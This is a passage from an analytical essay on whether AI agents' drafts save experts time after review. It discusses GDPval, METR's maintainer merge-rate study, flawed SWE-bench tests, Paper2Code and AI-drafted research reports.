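The 78 minutes is also an average over all the issues. If the agent passed mainly on the shorter ones, the table's figure for the saving is too high for patches that passed and too low for those that failed.

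### Review time and missed errors

Review can take up much of the time saved. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured review time on professional tasks such as legal and financial work. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, compared with an estimated 404 minutes to do the task themselves. If reviewing code also took 27% of the time needed to do the work from scratch, reviewing a METR patch would take 21 minutes. The saving would then fall to 31 minutes for patches that passed the tests and 9 minutes for those that failed.

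Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, estimated the total time for an expert who tries the model once:

expected time = generation + review + (1 − w) × time from scratch

Here w is the share of drafts that experts preferred to a human's work. For GPT-5, w was 39% and generating a draft took about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would be slower than working without a model.

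This formula works much like pass/fail scoring because it assumes the expert discards every losing draft and starts again. Many of those drafts were probably worth repairing. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that if no losing draft needed repair, the expert would work 3.56 times as fast instead of 1.12 times. The true figure depends on repair times that nobody measured. Even a perfect model couldn't raise the speedup much above 3.56 in this workflow, because the expert still has to review everything.

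Lijo also argues that time saved means little without a count of the errors that reviewers miss. The paper proposes a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra missed errors per task

If an agent's drafts save a researcher eight hours each, but one in 20 contains a bug that the researcher misses and wouldn't have introduced when working alone, the drafts save 8 / 0.05, or 160 hours, for each such bug. Using them saves time overall only if the bug takes less than that, about four working weeks, to put right. The disconnected penalty term in the earlier example could take longer if the researcher builds a whole project on it.

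In one experiment that Lijo reanalyzed, consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those who also got an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but had an error rate 24.5 percentage points higher. Using AI would break even on time if each wrong answer took 47 minutes to correct, which is longer than the 38 minutes the task took without AI.

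An inflated benchmark score could make this problem worse by persuading people to check less. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. The experiment used only one reviewer model, and people might react differently.

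### What maintainers would merge

METR's staff judged the patches in the August study, not the projects' maintainers. For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that uses automated tests to score patches.

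The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, though they may have guessed some from the style. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

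After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment is the earlier formula for a judge's errors with t = 0.68 and f = 0, which assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the adjusted rate in the example would be 41%, not 50%. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval is 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's published error bars leave out this uncertainty.

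The choice of grader also greatly changes METR's time horizon estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work but about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but less confident in the exact figures, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

### Partial credit from maintainers

The maintainers also gave a form of partial credit by rating each patch's progress toward being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they must have rejected some that they rated 80% or higher.

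Some AI patches were also near misses. When METR counted a patch as successful if its rating was above 80%, the unadjusted gap between human judgments and test scores shrank from 35 points to 24, so near misses account for about a third of the gap. Maintainers thought most of the other patches that passed the tests but were rejected needed more than finishing touches.

Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its unsuccessful patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Such patches are probably easier to repair than ones that don't work, so Opus 4's patches may be more useful than 3.7 Sonnet's despite the similar merge rates.

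A progress rating, like a checklist score, isn't an estimate of repair time. METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper patch from scratch, but its write-up reports neither figure. Calculating time saved also requires the repair time, which METR didn't ask about.

### How far the results apply

METR's staff found no mergeable patches in the August study, whereas the maintainers in the later study would have accepted a good share of the patches that passed the tests. The tasks in the August study were also much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Replicating a paper usually takes far more than 17 lines, so the August study may be closer to research work in size.

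Some conditions of the March study favored the agents, such as METR's instruction to the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which were the most common problem in August. But each agent had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

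The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. As of November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, includes no repeat of the study with newer models. The 24-point gap may have changed considerably since the study was done.

In a METR trial, early 2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the new trial probably understated the benefit. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

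### Tests that reject good work

Automated tests can also fail patches that a maintainer would accept. To check for this, METR showed maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue, but it hadn't chosen the patches at random.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger problem. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%:

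| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentions |
| Tests check features the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

These results don't necessarily conflict with METR's. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. A patch that fails a faulty test may also have real faults.

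Still, METR's gap depends on how many good patches the tests reject. The models' patches failed the tests on a little over 40% of tasks. If maintainers would have merged a tenth of those patches, the adjusted merge rate would rise by about six points and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training. This can help them pass a faulty test, because they may already know the function name it requires. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken as well. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Automated tests can therefore fail correct solutions and pass incorrect ones, just as an LLM judge can.

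### When researchers judge or take over an agent's work

None of the studies below compares the time a researcher saves by reusing an agent's work with that work's benchmark score, and apparently no published study does so for machine learning research.

*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what human reviewers would accept or repair. Its system, PaperCoder, writes a code repository from a machine learning paper. The study asked first authors to rank repositories that different systems had written for their own papers, and 22 of 25 preferred PaperCoder's. 92% said PaperCoder's best repository would make reproducing the paper easier than starting from scratch.

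Automated grades matched the authors' preferences fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.78 when the judge, o3-mini, could compare each repository with the official code, and 0.73 when it had only the paper. This suggests that a higher score can mean more useful code. But some of the systems were weak, including one that saw only the paper's abstract, which made the ranking easier than it would be among several strong systems.

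PaperCoder's drafts were far from complete by PaperBench's standards, scoring 45% with o3-mini and 51% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the code-only version. The author survey covered different papers, so these scores can't be matched with the authors' answers. But the two results together suggest that a draft with a middling score can still be a better starting point than no code.

The survey collected the authors' opinions, and nobody timed them doing the work. A paper's first author can also spot mistakes in the code much faster than an outsider can, and outsiders are more likely to need the code.

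Seo and colleagues also tried to run PaperCoder's code for five papers and had to change only 0.81% of the lines on average. The number of changed lines is a poor measure of the time needed to find them. Moving the misplaced call in the penalty example, for instance, would change only a line or two. Code that runs may also still be wrong. When annotators compared the results of five repositories with those in the papers, four matched at least partly, but one failed because of a problem in its loss function.

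A replication is easier to check than an answer to a new research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

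The reviewers rejected both projects, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, without human help, but they drew broad conclusions from small or poorly chosen datasets. A rubric that gave much of its credit for working code could have given both projects high scores.

The reviewers still valued some of the work, including the literature reviews and a few minor findings. One agent also supplied a script that reproduced all its results, although its code was scattered across folders rather than organized into clear, reusable parts. Kirgis and colleagues didn't measure how long it would take to turn any of this into a good paper. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

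Outside machine learning, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, recorded how long thirteen climate scientists spent revising an AI-drafted report on the stability of Atlantic Ocean currents with the help of an AI assistant. The scientists spent about 46.5 hours in total, including review and repair, and estimated that a comparable report would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

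The baseline for this result is weak because no group wrote the report without AI. The scientists' own estimates are also hard to reconcile. A normal time of 100 to 200 hours implies a speedup of about two to four times, but 38% of them estimated seven times or more. The logged hours may also miss work done outside the software.

The share of an agent's work that people keep is easier to measure than the time saved, but it can mislead. The climate scientists kept most of the AI's text, but they added so much that the report more than doubled in length and 58.3% of its final content came from them. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users kept about 60% of the agents' code in the versions they saved. That figure doesn't measure the time users spent checking the code they kept, which could have taken hours even if deleting the rest took seconds.
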